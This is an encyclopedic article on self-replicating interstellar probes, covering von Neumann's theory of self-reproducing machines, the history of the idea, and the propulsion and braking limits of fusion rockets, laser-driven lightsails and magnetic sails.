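# Self-replicating AI probes and the engineering limits of interstellar travel

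## What a self-replicating interstellar probe is

A self-replicating interstellar probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that would travel to another star, build copies of itself from the rock, ice and gas it found there, and send those copies on to further stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s worked out how a machine could reproduce. The idea's appeal is mostly economic, because the sender would pay only for the first few probes.

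Whether a machine could do all this unaided depends on several engineering problems that have little in common. The probe has to reach a useful speed and later slow down, keep working through a crossing of decades or centuries, set up an industry on a body nobody has visited, run it without advice from home, and pass on an accurate copy of its own design. If a probe fails at any of these, its line of descent ends. Von Neumann solved the more basic puzzle of whether a machine can copy itself at all.

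### Von Neumann's logic of self-reproduction

Organisms produce other organisms as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones, whereas machines appear to produce only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must hold a full description of its product as well as the rules for assembling it. This suggests that in a line of machines building machines, each should be simpler than the one before. Self-copying looks even harder, because a machine with a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of that plan, and so on without end.

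Von Neumann gave his answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited them after von Neumann's death and published them in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann imagined a large container in which an unlimited supply of ready-made parts floats about. About a dozen kinds of part are enough, including girders, switches, a "muscle" that contracts, and devices that weld and cut. The description of a machine is also built from these parts, as a long chain of girders in which a link with a side piece stands for 1 and a bare link stands for 0.

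The self-reproducing machine has three working units.

- The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X out of the floating parts.
- The copier, B, takes any description and duplicates it, whatever it describes.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order, joins their products together and cuts them loose.

Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself, and attach its description, φ(A + B + C), to it. The controller first has the copier duplicate the description. The constructor then builds a new A + B + C, using up one of the two descriptions. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases the pair. The result is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), the same as what the process began with.

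In this version the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out that this can be fixed by having the copier make three copies. In an earlier lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), von Neumann had used a different order that avoids the problem. The parent first builds the new machine, then copies the description and inserts the copy into the new machine, keeping its own.

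The machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Because the new machine gets its description from the copier, the description has to cover A, B and C but not itself, which stops the regress. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose an X that contains them.

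Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle report a comparison in which ribosomes and their supporting machinery serve as the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase as the copier, the molecules that switch genes on and off as the controller, and DNA as the description. The match is loose in places, but bacteria and other living cells show that self-replication is physically possible.

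A fourth unit, D, can be anything. If the description covers A + B + C + D, the machine produces D along with the copy of itself. In a starship, A, B and C correspond to the replicator, the part of the probe that does the copying, and D to the engine, tanks and shielding that carry it. A random change to the D part of the description passes to all later generations, while a change to the A, B or C part usually leaves the next generation unable to replicate.

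Von Neumann proved that machine self-reproduction is logically possible and that the downhill rule fails above some threshold of complexity. He had no good estimate of the threshold but guessed that it was in the millions of parts, for parts as simple as his. He later moved the problem to an abstract grid of cells that all obey the same simple rules. Complete self-copying machines of this kind now run on desktop computers. In one that Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published in 1995, the machine itself takes up 6,329 cells and its description takes up 145,315.

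Von Neumann told his audience that by starting from ready-made parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also put off the question of fuel and energy, thinking he might add a battery to the list of parts later. His model leaves out most of the engineering of a real probe, since no unit in his container digs or smelts ore, no bearing has to fit its shaft to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and nothing wears out.

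Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, argued that giving a replicator floating parts is not cheating, since human beings also reproduce only in an environment well stocked with air, water and food. But he conceded that a starprobe will not find its components ready-made, and must carry far more descriptive data than any replicating machine yet built. Engineers measure how much a replicating system makes for itself as closure, the share of its own parts, usually by mass, that it can make from local material. The parts it cannot make and must bring along are called vitamins. A probe that sets out with vitamins for ten copies can have at most ten descendants in all, however rich the places it visits, because it cannot replenish its vitamins along the way.

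A very versatile constructor does not necessarily have high closure. For example, a printer that can make any shape in plastic still cannot make its own motors. Freitas and Merkle relay a caution from Barry McMullin, who has written on von Neumann's theory, that it takes real work to ensure that a "universal" constructor can construct itself.

### How the idea reached the stars

Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever described a self-replicating machine in connection with interstellar travel, so they prefer the term "self-replicating probe" to "von Neumann probe".

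Interstellar probes were proposed before self-replicating ones. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, published in *Nature*, Bracewell (1960) suggested that an advanced society searching for others would do better to send machines than to beam radio signals at stars. It might send modest probes to about a thousand stars, out to perhaps 100 light-years. Each probe would orbit its star at a comfortable distance, draw power from the starlight, listen for radio transmissions and repeat them back to the senders. It would carry a computer and a large store of information so that it could then hold a conversation. Every probe would come from the home world, so searching ten thousand stars would cost ten times as much as searching a thousand.

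The 1966 volume made von Neumann's full argument available, but some years passed before anyone joined the two ideas in the technical literature. Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib, who in 1974 imagined self-reproducing machines spreading outward in a sphere from their home planet and wondered what would happen if they began to mutate. Two papers from 1980 then gave the subject its present shape. Freitas worked out the masses and materials for a complete replicating starship. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, assumed that any advanced civilisation would launch such probes, and inferred from the absence of probes here that no such civilisations exist.

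Tipler also put the economic case most plainly, in a passage that the website Centauri Dreams reprinted in April 2026. With replication, the senders need only build enough probes to be sure that one copies itself somewhere else. This answers the usual objection to probes, which is the expense of putting one around each of an enormous number of stars. If every probe made two successful copies, the thirty-fourth generation would outnumber the ten billion stars that Bracewell counted as possible homes for life. Real expansion would be slower, since the copies have to cross space and find stars that no other copy has reached, and the calculation assumes that copying succeeds every time.

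### One life cycle

A rocket engine or a laser beam first gets the probe up to speed. Engineers express how much propulsion it needs as delta-v, the total change of speed a spacecraft can or must achieve. The probe then coasts for most of the flight through the thin gas and dust between the stars, with no source of spare parts beyond what it carries.

A replicating probe has to brake near its target, because it cannot mine a moon while travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. An ordinary scientific probe can take its pictures as it flies past, though Bailer-Jones (2026) estimates in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* that such a flyby would last only a few hours. Braking with a rocket doubles the delta-v the probe needs.

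Once in orbit, the probe surveys the planets, moons and asteroids to find ones that hold the elements it needs in a form its equipment can extract. Even from the nearest star, sending a question to Earth and getting an answer would take eight and a half years, so the probe has to choose its sources itself.

The probe then lands a seed factory, which it uses to grow enough industry to build a copy of itself. Because the seed is much smaller than the ship it must produce, it first makes more factory equipment. It starts building probes, each with its own seed, only once the factory is large enough. Copying the design into the new probe's memory corresponds to von Neumann's copier, and probably takes the fewest resources of any step in the cycle. Relaunch probably takes among the most, because a rocket-driven probe needs full tanks again, and one that left home on a laser beam needs another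 giant laser built at its destination.

A probe's replication time runs from its arrival at a star to the launch of its copies. Freitas allowed about 51 years for the flight to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, including four years of acceleration and four of braking. The seed then takes 500 years to grow into a factory, and the factory takes another 500 to build one new probe, so a generation lasts roughly a thousand years. With those figures, doubling the ship's speed would shorten a generation by only 2 or 3%.

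### The scale of the problem, and three meanings of "feasible"

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, or about 270,000 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has covered 172 of those Earth-Sun distances in nearly 50 years. In November 2026 it was one light-day from Earth, so a radio signal took 24 hours to reach it (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*). Proxima is about 1,550 light-days away, and Voyager, which moves at 17 km/s, would take some 75,000 years to travel that far.

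To arrive in 50 years, a probe would have to average 8.5% of the speed of light (0.085c), which Bailer-Jones gives as 25,000 km/s, around 1,500 times Voyager's speed. The 50-year limit comes from wanting results within a human lifetime, a requirement Bailer-Jones questions at the end of his article. If nobody were waiting for the results, a probe could travel more slowly, provided it still worked when it arrived. It seems best to treat 0.085c as a benchmark for comparing engines, not as a minimum speed for such a probe.

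People who call a self-replicating interstellar probe feasible can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about these probes comes from switching between those meanings.

In the weakest sense, calling such a probe possible means that known physics permits it. Bailer-Jones calls fusion rockets and laser-driven sails "physically possible" in this sense, but describes a 50-year mission to Proxima as well beyond present capabilities. Von Neumann's proof shows even less, since it rules out a logical obstacle but hardly addresses the physics.

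A stronger claim is that someone has designed a self-replicating probe on paper, with masses, energies and components that anyone can check. Such designs vary widely in what they assume. Freitas calculated many of his component masses by scaling up an existing starship study, assumed roughly a tenfold improvement on the space and manufacturing technology of 1980, and warned that his design was not a set of blueprints.

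The strongest evidence is a working device that somebody has built. The demonstrated speed record for craft leaving the solar system is a few tens of kilometres per second. For replication, Freitas could already cite simple physical devices by Penrose, Jacobson and Morowitz that reproduced themselves, some so simple that about 30 bits described them completely. However, they did so only in specially favourable surroundings, where the experimenters had supplied the hard parts. No machine has yet made a working copy of itself from raw rock.

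Whichever standard one picks, a probe must also carry all the systems needed to meet it on a single ship. A heavier factory needs more fuel to stop at its destination, and launching that extra fuel takes still more. In Freitas's design, fusion fuel makes up about 94% of the finished probe's mass, and the factory must collect that much again at the destination before the first copy can leave.

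## Reaching interstellar speed

A rocket gains speed by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Early in the flight most of the push goes into moving propellant that the rocket has yet to use, so extra speed soon becomes expensive. If a ship of mass m ejects a small mass dm at exhaust velocity vₑ, conservation of momentum gives the ship an extra speed of vₑ × dm/m. Adding up these gains from full tanks to empty ones gives the rocket equation:

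delta-v = exhaust velocity × ln(mass ratio)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty tanks, and ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket needs a mass ratio of 2.7 to reach its own exhaust velocity, 7.4 to reach twice that velocity, 20 to reach three times, and 22,000 to reach ten times. In practice, a rocket can cruise at perhaps three or four times its exhaust velocity.

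Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen gives about the fastest exhaust of any chemical propellant, 4.5 km/s. Most real rockets have a mass ratio below 20, but even with a ratio of 100, such a rocket would gain only 20.7 km/s. (Bailer-Jones gives 13.5 km/s for this case, but that is the result for a mass ratio of 20.) Slingshots past the planets can add to that, but the total stays at a few tens of kilometres per second. To reach the benchmark of 0.085c, or 25,000 km/s, a chemical rocket would need a mass ratio with about 2,400 digits. In *Propellantless space exploration*, Kezerashvili (2025) imagines using the whole observable universe as chemical propellant for a payload of one proton, which would reach only 735 km/s, or a quarter of one per cent of the speed of light.

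Building a bigger chemical rocket is therefore no help. The designer has to find a much faster exhaust, or leave the propellant at home.

### Nuclear rockets

Chemical combustion releases around 10 megajoules per kilogram of fuel, and nuclear reactions release around 100 million megajoules. Bailer-Jones calculates that if all the nuclear energy went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 14,000 km/s, or 0.05c. A mass ratio of 6 would then be enough to reach the benchmark speed. The difficulty is getting the energy into the exhaust without destroying the engine.

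A nuclear thermal rocket uses a reactor to heat hydrogen, which escapes through an ordinary nozzle. The American NERVA programme tested such engines in the 1960s. Because the reactor fuel and the engine melt if the hydrogen gets much hotter than 3,000 K, the exhaust velocity is at most about 10 km/s, roughly twice that of a chemical rocket.

The fission-fragment rocket avoids this limit by using the reaction products as exhaust. Its fuel is dust-sized grains, small enough for the fragments of split atoms to escape, and a magnetic field steers the charged fragments backwards. Bailer-Jones describes a 2012 design by Robert Werka and colleagues that has a 1-gigawatt reactor, an engine mass of 110 tonnes and an exhaust velocity of 5,170 km/s, or 0.017c.

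That exhaust is fast, but the engine produces little of it. Even if all the reactor's power went into the exhaust, the engine would expel only about 6.5 kg a day. The benchmark speed requires a mass ratio of about 130, so the engine alone, with no payload, would need about 14,000 tonnes of fuel and 6,000 years to burn it. With 30 tonnes of fuel, the same engine would reach about 1,250 km/s. This is consistent with Bailer-Jones's "rather optimistic" estimate that such a rocket would take a thousand years to reach Proxima Centauri.

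A starship engine needs high power for its mass as well as high exhaust velocity. Each kilogram of ship moving at 0.085c has about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy. To supply this within ten years, an engine must deliver roughly a megawatt for every kilogram it pushes, including its own mass. The fission-fragment reactor produces about 9 kilowatts per kilogram of engine.

Explosions can get more power out of a light engine. Project Orion, which NASA researched in the 1960s, would have set off a series of small fission bombs behind a ship, with a thick "pusher plate" to absorb the momentum of the debris. The same 0.05c ceiling applies to the debris, and real bombs would fall short of it because their casings and unburnt fuel also fly out. The engineers ran tests with conventional explosives before the nuclear test ban treaty ended the project.

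Fission also needs a critical mass, which sets a minimum size for each bomb, whereas a fusion pulse rocket can use very small explosions because fusion has no critical mass. The preferred fuel is a mixture of deuterium and helium-3, because its fusion products, a helium-4 nucleus and a proton, are electrically charged and can be directed by a magnetic nozzle. Deuterium fuses more easily with tritium, but that reaction gives much of its energy to a neutron, which a magnetic field cannot steer.

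The British Interplanetary Society developed Project Daedalus, the best-known design of this kind, in the 1970s, and Freitas later scaled it up for his replicating probe. Daedalus had two stages and a total mass of over 50,000 tonnes, about 20 times the mass of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Almost all of it was fuel, in pellets of 3 grams for the first stage and 0.3 grams for the second. Beams of high-energy electrons would compress and heat 250 pellets a second for a total of four years. With an exhaust velocity of 0.033c, the ship would reach 0.123c and carry a 450-tonne payload to Barnard's Star in about half a century. It would then fly past the star because it would carry no fuel for braking.

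Each first-stage pellet was to release 170 gigajoules. At 250 pellets a second, this comes to about 42 terawatts, roughly double humanity's total rate of energy use, or 0.85 megawatts per kilogram of the fully fuelled ship. On paper, then, Daedalus has the power that the fission-fragment rocket lacks.

The nearest thing to a working version of this engine is the National Ignition Facility, a laboratory in California that heats fuel pellets with a laser instead of electron beams. In 2022 it became the first to get more energy out of a fusing pellet than the laser had delivered to it, although powering the laser took far more. By Bailer-Jones's comparison, laser fusion has so far yielded about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus requires, and the facility fires one or two pellets a day, while Daedalus would fire over 20 million. Together, these gaps make the average fusion power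 about a hundred billion times too low. That figure slightly overstates how far the technology has to go, since the facility wasn't designed to fire quickly. On the other hand, Daedalus's fuel has to be hotter to fuse than the deuterium and tritium the facility uses.

Helium-3 is very rare on Earth, though the solar wind has implanted some in the Moon's surface. If the ship carries equal numbers of deuterium and helium-3 atoms, helium-3 makes up three-fifths of the fuel mass, or around 30,000 tonnes for a ship the size of Daedalus. A replicating probe with this engine would need a fresh supply at every star.

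Fusion could also run continuously in a direct fusion drive, a proposed reactor that holds its hot, electrically charged gas in a ring and uses the heat to expel an inert propellant. In a 2019 study, Samuel Cohen and colleagues suggest an exhaust velocity of 0.05c with deuterium as the propellant. Like the fission-fragment rocket, the drive is limited by its power. Bailer-Jones judges that even its designers' target for power per kilogram is far below what a fast starship needs.

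The table applies the rocket equation to each engine. The exhaust velocities come from Bailer-Jones, except for the ion engine's. Physics Today's *Let's send the DOE to Alpha Centauri* gives that as about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light.

| Engine | Exhaust velocity | Mass ratio needed for 0.085c | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.5 km/s | about 10²⁴⁰⁰ | in routine use |
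| Nuclear thermal | 10 km/s | about 10¹¹⁰⁰ | engines tested in the 1960s |
| Ion | 30 km/s | about 10³⁶⁰ | in routine use |
| Fission fragment | 5,170 km/s | about 130 | paper design |
| Daedalus fusion pulse | 10,000 km/s | about 13 | paper design |
| Direct fusion drive | 15,000 km/s | about 5 | paper design |

Every engine that people have run would need an absurdly high mass ratio to reach interstellar speed, and engines with reasonable ratios exist only as designs. Antimatter would in theory provide more energy per kilogram than any of their fuels, but Kezerashvili notes enormous practical difficulties in confining it.

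### Pushing a sail with a laser

A lightsail carries no propellant because light pushes it. Light of energy E has momentum E/c, and a mirror that reflects it straight back receives twice that momentum. The force is only 6.7 billionths of a newton per watt, so a one-gigawatt beam exerts a force about equal to the weight of 700 grams on Earth.

Sunlight is too weak to push a sail to interstellar speed. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, it exerts 9.1 millionths of a newton per square metre on a perfect mirror. A future sail that first passed close to the Sun might reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres per second. That would be very useful within the solar system, but a trip to the stars would still take thousands of years.

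A laser can concentrate far more light on the sail. If the beam delivers a total energy E to a sail of mass m, the sail's momentum is 2E/c, and its final speed is

v = 2E/(mc)

as long as E is small compared with the sail's rest energy, mc². For a 10-gram sail at 0.085c, the energy is about 11 gigawatt-hours. Only some 8.5% of this ends up as the sail's kinetic energy, because the reflected light carries off the rest. (With this formula, the efficiency is simply the final speed as a fraction of c.)

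A large power station produces eleven gigawatt-hours in about half a day, but delivering that energy to the sail in time is difficult. The most powerful long-running lasers today produce about 1 megawatt, so one of them would have to shine on the sail for some 15 months. Bailer-Jones calculates that by the time the sail reached just 0.01c, it would be 45 times as far away as the Sun is from the Earth. At that distance, diffraction would spread light with a wavelength of one micrometre from a 10-metre telescope over a spot about 1,600 km wide. (The 800 km in the article is the radius.) A sail a few metres across would catch less than a billionth of the light.

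The sail therefore has to reach full speed while the spot is still about as small as the sail. Lin, de Sterke and colleagues (2025), in *Photonic lightsails*, a review of the field, calculate that a laser array about a kilometre across can keep its whole beam on a 10-square-metre sail for around 10 million kilometres, or 7% of the distance to the Sun. This fixes the power. A constant force 2P/c acting over a distance L gives the sail a kinetic energy of 2PL/c, and setting this equal to ½mv² gives

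P = mcv²/(4L)

Accelerating the 10-gram sail to 0.085c, with L at 10 million kilometres, would take a 49-gigawatt beam. The push would last about 13 minutes, at more than 3,000 times the Earth's gravity. The usable distance L shrinks in proportion to the width of the array, so an array 100 metres across would need ten times the power. A wider sail would stay in the beam longer but also weigh more.

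Breakthrough Starshot, the largest effort so far to develop this idea, aimed to send a craft of a few grams at a higher speed, about 20% of the speed of light. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes the current version of the concept, in which a mothership in orbit releases sails about 5 metres wide and less than a micrometre thick. An array of 100 million small lasers on the ground then pushes each sail for ten minutes with 100 gigawatts.

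Real launches would take more energy than the simple formula gives. Breakthrough Initiatives, the organisation behind Starshot, estimates "a few gigawatt hours" per launch, which is close to the theoretical minimum for a one-gram craft at 0.2c. The detailed design that Klupar (2018) presented for the project had a 3.8-gram sail, a 200-gigawatt array 2.8 km across, and 68 gigawatt-hours of stored energy per shot. The formula gives about 10 gigawatt-hours for that mass and speed. Some of the remaining energy would be lost as heat in the lasers, and some would miss the sail.

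### The state of lightsail hardware

The laser array is the part furthest from being built. Benford, who led Starshot's sail team for several years, puts the array's size and power about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. The lasers have to keep their light waves in step to form a single beam, and laboratories have managed this with tens of lasers, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The array would also have to cancel the atmosphere's distortion of the beam by tracking a beacon laser on a satellite and making millions of corrections a second.

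Nobody has found a physical reason why a bigger array should fail, and much of the problem is cost. The 2025 review by Lin and colleagues estimates a price of close to a trillion dollars with current technology. It reports that the price of suitable laser light has halved every four years and that, if this continued, the array would cost billions in about 30 years. Benford hopes for $10 billion and says that lasers must first become 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. Both price reductions depend on other industries buying enormous numbers of lasers in the meantime.

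The sail has to be thin and highly reflective, and it has to absorb almost none of the laser light. With 50 gigawatts on 10 square metres, a sail that absorbed one part in 100,000 of the light would take in 50 kilowatts per square metre. A perfect radiator at 1,000 K emits about 57 kilowatts per square metre from each face, but very thin films are usually poor radiators. As the sail speeds up, the Doppler effect also stretches the wavelength of the light it receives, by 22% at 0.2c, and the material has to stay reflective and cool over that whole range.

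Silicon nitride is the leading candidate for the sail material. Scientific American found that Starshot's engineers had pieced sails together only at the scale of millimetres. Others have since made a larger reflective sheet, which Greenwood (2026) describes in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*. It is 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres square, and is patterned with more than a billion tiny features. Richard Norte of Delft University of Technology co-led the work. The sheet is an advance in manufacturing, but a 10-square-metre sail would have nearly 3,000 times its area.

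The sail must also stay in the beam. It can veer off course within milliseconds, but near the end of the push a signal takes about half a minute to travel between the laser and the sail, so nobody on the ground can correct it. The beam itself has to push the sail back to the centre. A cone-shaped sail allows this, and in early experiments Benford and colleagues found that a carbon cone 5 cm wide rode stably on a microwave beam. Flat sails are easier to make at full size, and fine gratings on their surface can give the same effect by deflecting some of the light sideways so that each half of the sail pushes towards the middle. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Say They’ve Figured Out a Way to Get to Alpha Centauri*, reports that a team at Texas A&M University has already used laser light to move devices with such patterns, smaller than the width of a hair, in three dimensions.

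A force towards the centre of the beam is not enough to keep a sail stable, however. There is no air in a vacuum to damp the sail's oscillations, and repeated disturbances may eventually push it out of the beam. *Asymptotic stability of laser-driven lightsails* (Lin, van Ravenstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes using relativistic effects to provide the damping. When a sail drifts sideways, the laser light appears to reach it at a slight angle, and a suitable grating turns this angle into a force against the drift. When a sail rotates, the edge moving away from the laser receives redder light, which carries less momentum, and the uneven push slows the rotation.

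In their calculations, gratings damped the motion several times better than plain mirrors over the full range of colours in a flight to 0.2c, and about a thousand times better over a narrow range. This seems to answer, at least in principle, the objection that a passive sail could never settle down. However, the model is two-dimensional and treats the sail as rigid, whereas a real sail would be a floppy membrane, perhaps tens of nanometres thick. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails*, reports that Chao Shen and Jiaze Li of the Harbin Institute of Technology also expect the light itself to exert drag on a sail moving at a significant fraction of c.

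Students at Cornell University have begun testing light sails in orbit. Their satellite Alpha left the International Space Station on 2 December 2025 and released a sail that flew as an independent spacecraft, the first to do so according to *Successful Deployment of the First Free-Flying Light Sail* (2026). Cornell University's *Alpha Design* describes the sail as one metre square and carrying four "ChipSats", complete miniature spacecraft weighing 4.2 grams each. The mission's leader, quoted by Williams (2026) in *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*, said that no spacecraft so small had previously sent complete packets of data to the ground. *Sailing to the Stars ISS Experiment* describes a companion experiment inside the station in August 2025, in which an astronaut tested two devices for releasing such sails three times each.

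The Cornell sail mission tested how to fold, release and communicate with a very light craft. No laser pushed the sail, and at its low altitude air drag was stronger than the pressure of sunlight. According to ARRL's *“Space Sailors” Seeking Download Help from Ham Radio Operators* (2025), it was expected to fall out of orbit after about 48 hours. Its four ChipSats alone weighed about 17 grams, more than the whole craft in the 11-gigawatt-hour example.

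### Where Breakthrough Starshot stands

The investor Yuri Milner announced Starshot in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. Its executive director, Pete Worden, has since told Scientific American, "We have put the program on hold", and added that he was trying to pass parts of it to others. *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Benford, 2026) dates the pause to 2024 and says the project has not been cancelled. The Breakthrough Initiatives project page does not mention a pause, which may be why some news stories still describe Starshot as active.

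How much Milner spent is disputed. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan inspired the project, told Scientific American that "there was no $100 million" and that his own group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford says the magazine put the total at $4.5 million, which he rejects as absurd for a project with thirty contracts and years of meetings. Even his own estimate, $25 million, is only a quarter of the pledge. Benford took part in the project and is defending it, and outsiders cannot easily check either total because the final report remains unpublished.

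The two accounts agree more closely on the technical results than their titles suggest. The magazine reported that the research teams had found no technical flaw in the basic plan. Benford says that the main problems have credible solutions, but places the results at level 2 on engineers' nine-level scale of technology readiness, meaning that experiments have yet to confirm the concept. The next phase would fly sails on beams in the laboratory and then in orbit. It has no announced start date, and the original researchers have moved on to other work.

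### The slow option

Interstellar travel is already possible for a sender willing to wait. On 1 September 2026, the nonprofit Fermi Explorer Mission announced plans to launch a probe towards Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, before the end of 2029. The probe would arrive about 80,000 years later. In *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029*, Wall (2026) quotes a statement by the group's president, Philip Johnston, embracing the fact that nobody alive today will see the arrival.

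The probe would use electric propulsion, which draws power from solar panels to expel charged atoms at high speed. Such engines use little propellant, but they push very gently and lose power as they move away from the Sun. To compensate, the plan uses what its designers call a "perihelion pump". Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) explains that the probe would first drop into an orbit that takes it to 0.42 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and fire its engine mainly on these close passes, where the panels receive several times as much light as they would near the Earth. The same thrust also adds more energy when the craft is moving fast, because the energy gained is force times distance, and a fast craft covers more distance while the engine fires. An AI system from the research laboratory Physical Superintelligence proposed this trajectory.

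According to GeekWire, the craft would leave the solar system after 12 years of such passes and coast for 79,500 years at 24.2 km/s, covering about 6.4 light-years. Alpha Centauri is now 4.4 light-years away, but it is moving and will be a little over 6 light-years from the Sun by the time the probe arrives. Payload reports that the group aims to get at least 99% of the way within 80,000 years.

The craft would weigh 100 to 200 kg, carry a one-kilogram payload, and cost less than $15 million. The group has not yet raised all the money, and as of September 2026 it had not chosen a manufacturer. But the plan relies on proven hardware and does not require a new kind of engine.

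Fermi Explorer will lose power once it leaves the solar system and will be inert for practically the whole journey. It would show that people can aim something at another star. A replicating probe on the same path would have to restart after 80,000 years and begin mining, which is much harder than propelling it there.

### Speed against payload

Bailer-Jones considers fusion rockets and laser sails the most promising ways to reach a star within a human lifetime, but their payloads differ greatly in mass. The fusion rocket Daedalus would carry 450 tonnes, enough for a good deal of mining and manufacturing equipment. A fast lightsail would carry a few grams, which would have to include a replicating probe's replicator, computer and power supply. Accelerating one tonne to 0.085c by laser would take 100,000 times the energy of the 10-gram example, about as much electricity as the world generates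 in two weeks, even if all the light hit the sail. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar collectors around its star, could easily supply this energy, but nobody on Earth could today.

A heavier, slower probe is a possible compromise, because speed falls slowly as mass rises. With a given laser and sail material, a heavier craft can have a wider sail, which stays inside the beam over a longer distance and so recovers part of the lost speed. In the formula for P, the final speed therefore falls only as the fourth root of the mass. Benford reports the same relation for sail systems designed to minimise cost. Scaling the 10-gram example up to a tonne gives a speed of about 0.005c and a flight to Proxima of around 900 years. That delay might be tolerable for a machine like Freitas's, which spends a thousand years building after it lands. However, the sail would be over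 a kilometre across, and nobody has shown that such a large, thin membrane would hold together. The laser would also have to follow it for some 50 days, out to about 20 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

A fast craft could be a laser-driven sail of a few grams or a fusion rocket of many tonnes, but neither is available yet. The sail is somewhat closer because its most difficult part, the laser, stays at home, where engineers can build it in stages and repair it. A fusion rocket has to carry its most difficult part, the engine, and no one has yet built a fusion engine even on the ground.

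## Stopping at the target star

At 0.1c, a probe would cross a planetary system as wide as Neptune's orbit in about three and a half days. Daedalus and Starshot were designed for such a flyby, but a replicating probe has to lose nearly all its speed, and slowing down constrains its design at least as much as speeding up does.

### Braking with a rocket

The most direct method is to turn the ship around and fire the engine in the direction of travel. Because this doubles the delta-v, it squares the mass ratio, as Bailer-Jones points out. For a single-stage rocket with Daedalus's exhaust velocity of 0.033c and cruising speed of 0.123c, the mass ratios are

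flyby: e^(0.123/0.033) ≈ 42

stop: e^(0.246/0.033) ≈ 42² ≈ 1,700

The ship has to accelerate its braking fuel along with its payload. Each tonne that stops at the target requires 42 tonnes at cruising speed and 1,700 tonnes at launch. Stopping Daedalus's 450-tonne payload would take nearly 800,000 tonnes at launch, even if the engine and tanks weighed nothing.

A designer can instead keep the mass ratio at 42 by halving the cruising speed to about 0.06c. The trip to Barnard's Star then takes about a century, which is still much shorter than the replication time of Freitas's probe.

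To brake without fuel, a craft has to transfer its momentum to something it meets on the way. The candidates are the interstellar medium, the wind of charged particles flowing from the target star, and the star's light.

### Magnetic sails

A magnetic sail is a large loop of superconducting wire, joined to the craft by tethers. A current in the loop produces a magnetic field around it. Some of the hydrogen between the stars is ionised, so the craft runs into free protons at its cruising speed. The field bends their paths. If a proton's path curves tightly enough to fit within the loop, the proton goes back in the direction it came from.

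A proton of mass mₚ that bounces straight back takes momentum 2mₚv from a craft moving at speed v. If there are n protons in each cubic metre and the field reflects those within an area A, the craft reflects nAv of them a second, and the drag is

F = 2mₚnAv²

As the craft slows, it meets fewer protons per second and each takes away less momentum, so the drag falls. The fall is gentler than v² suggests, because slow protons are easier to turn and A therefore grows. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, computed the paths of protons through the field of a loop with radius R and current I, and found that the results fit

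A = 0.081 × πR² × [ln(I / (1.55 million amperes × v/c))]³

Gros knows of no physical argument for this form of the formula. The formula's most important feature is a minimum current, which is 155,000 amperes at 0.1c. Below that, the protons pass through almost undisturbed, however large the loop is. For a craft of given mass, the current that gives the shortest stopping distance is 2.7 times the minimum. Under the formula, the drag at that current falls to about a third of its initial value when the craft has slowed to a tenth of its cruising speed, and to under 2% at a hundredth.

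For a trip to Proxima at 0.1c, Gros calculates that the craft would need a loop 1,600 km in radius and have a mass of 1,500 tonnes, half of it in the sail. It would coast for 38 years and brake for 19. It would lose 90% of its speed in the first seven years of braking and take another twelve to slow to 100 km/s. If the trip could take 100 years, the loop's radius would fall to 430 km and the craft's mass to 400 tonnes.

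Gros calls these masses "daunting", and they are next to a gram-scale lightsail, but they compare fairly well with a rocket's. The 1,500-tonne craft has about 750 tonnes left for tethers and payload. To stop 750 tonnes from 0.1c, a rocket with Daedalus's exhaust velocity would have to weigh about 15,500 tonnes when it began to brake.

A slower craft can use a much lighter sail, because it needs a smaller loop and less current, which a thinner wire can carry. If the sail makes up half the craft's mass, the total mass is proportional to the square of the cruising speed, for a given gas density and braking distance. In Gros's example of a slow mission, the craft cruises at 1,000 km/s, or 0.0033c, to the star Trappist-1, 39.5 light-years away. It needs a loop only 47 km in radius and a total mass of 1.5 tonnes, but the journey takes 12,000 years. For a trip to Proxima at 0.01c, the same formulas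 give a craft of about 8 tonnes and a journey of roughly 500 years.

*Decelerating interstellar probes with magnetic sails* (Gros, 2018) concludes that this method suits only missions that do not need to arrive quickly, and suggests self-replicating robots as one possible payload.

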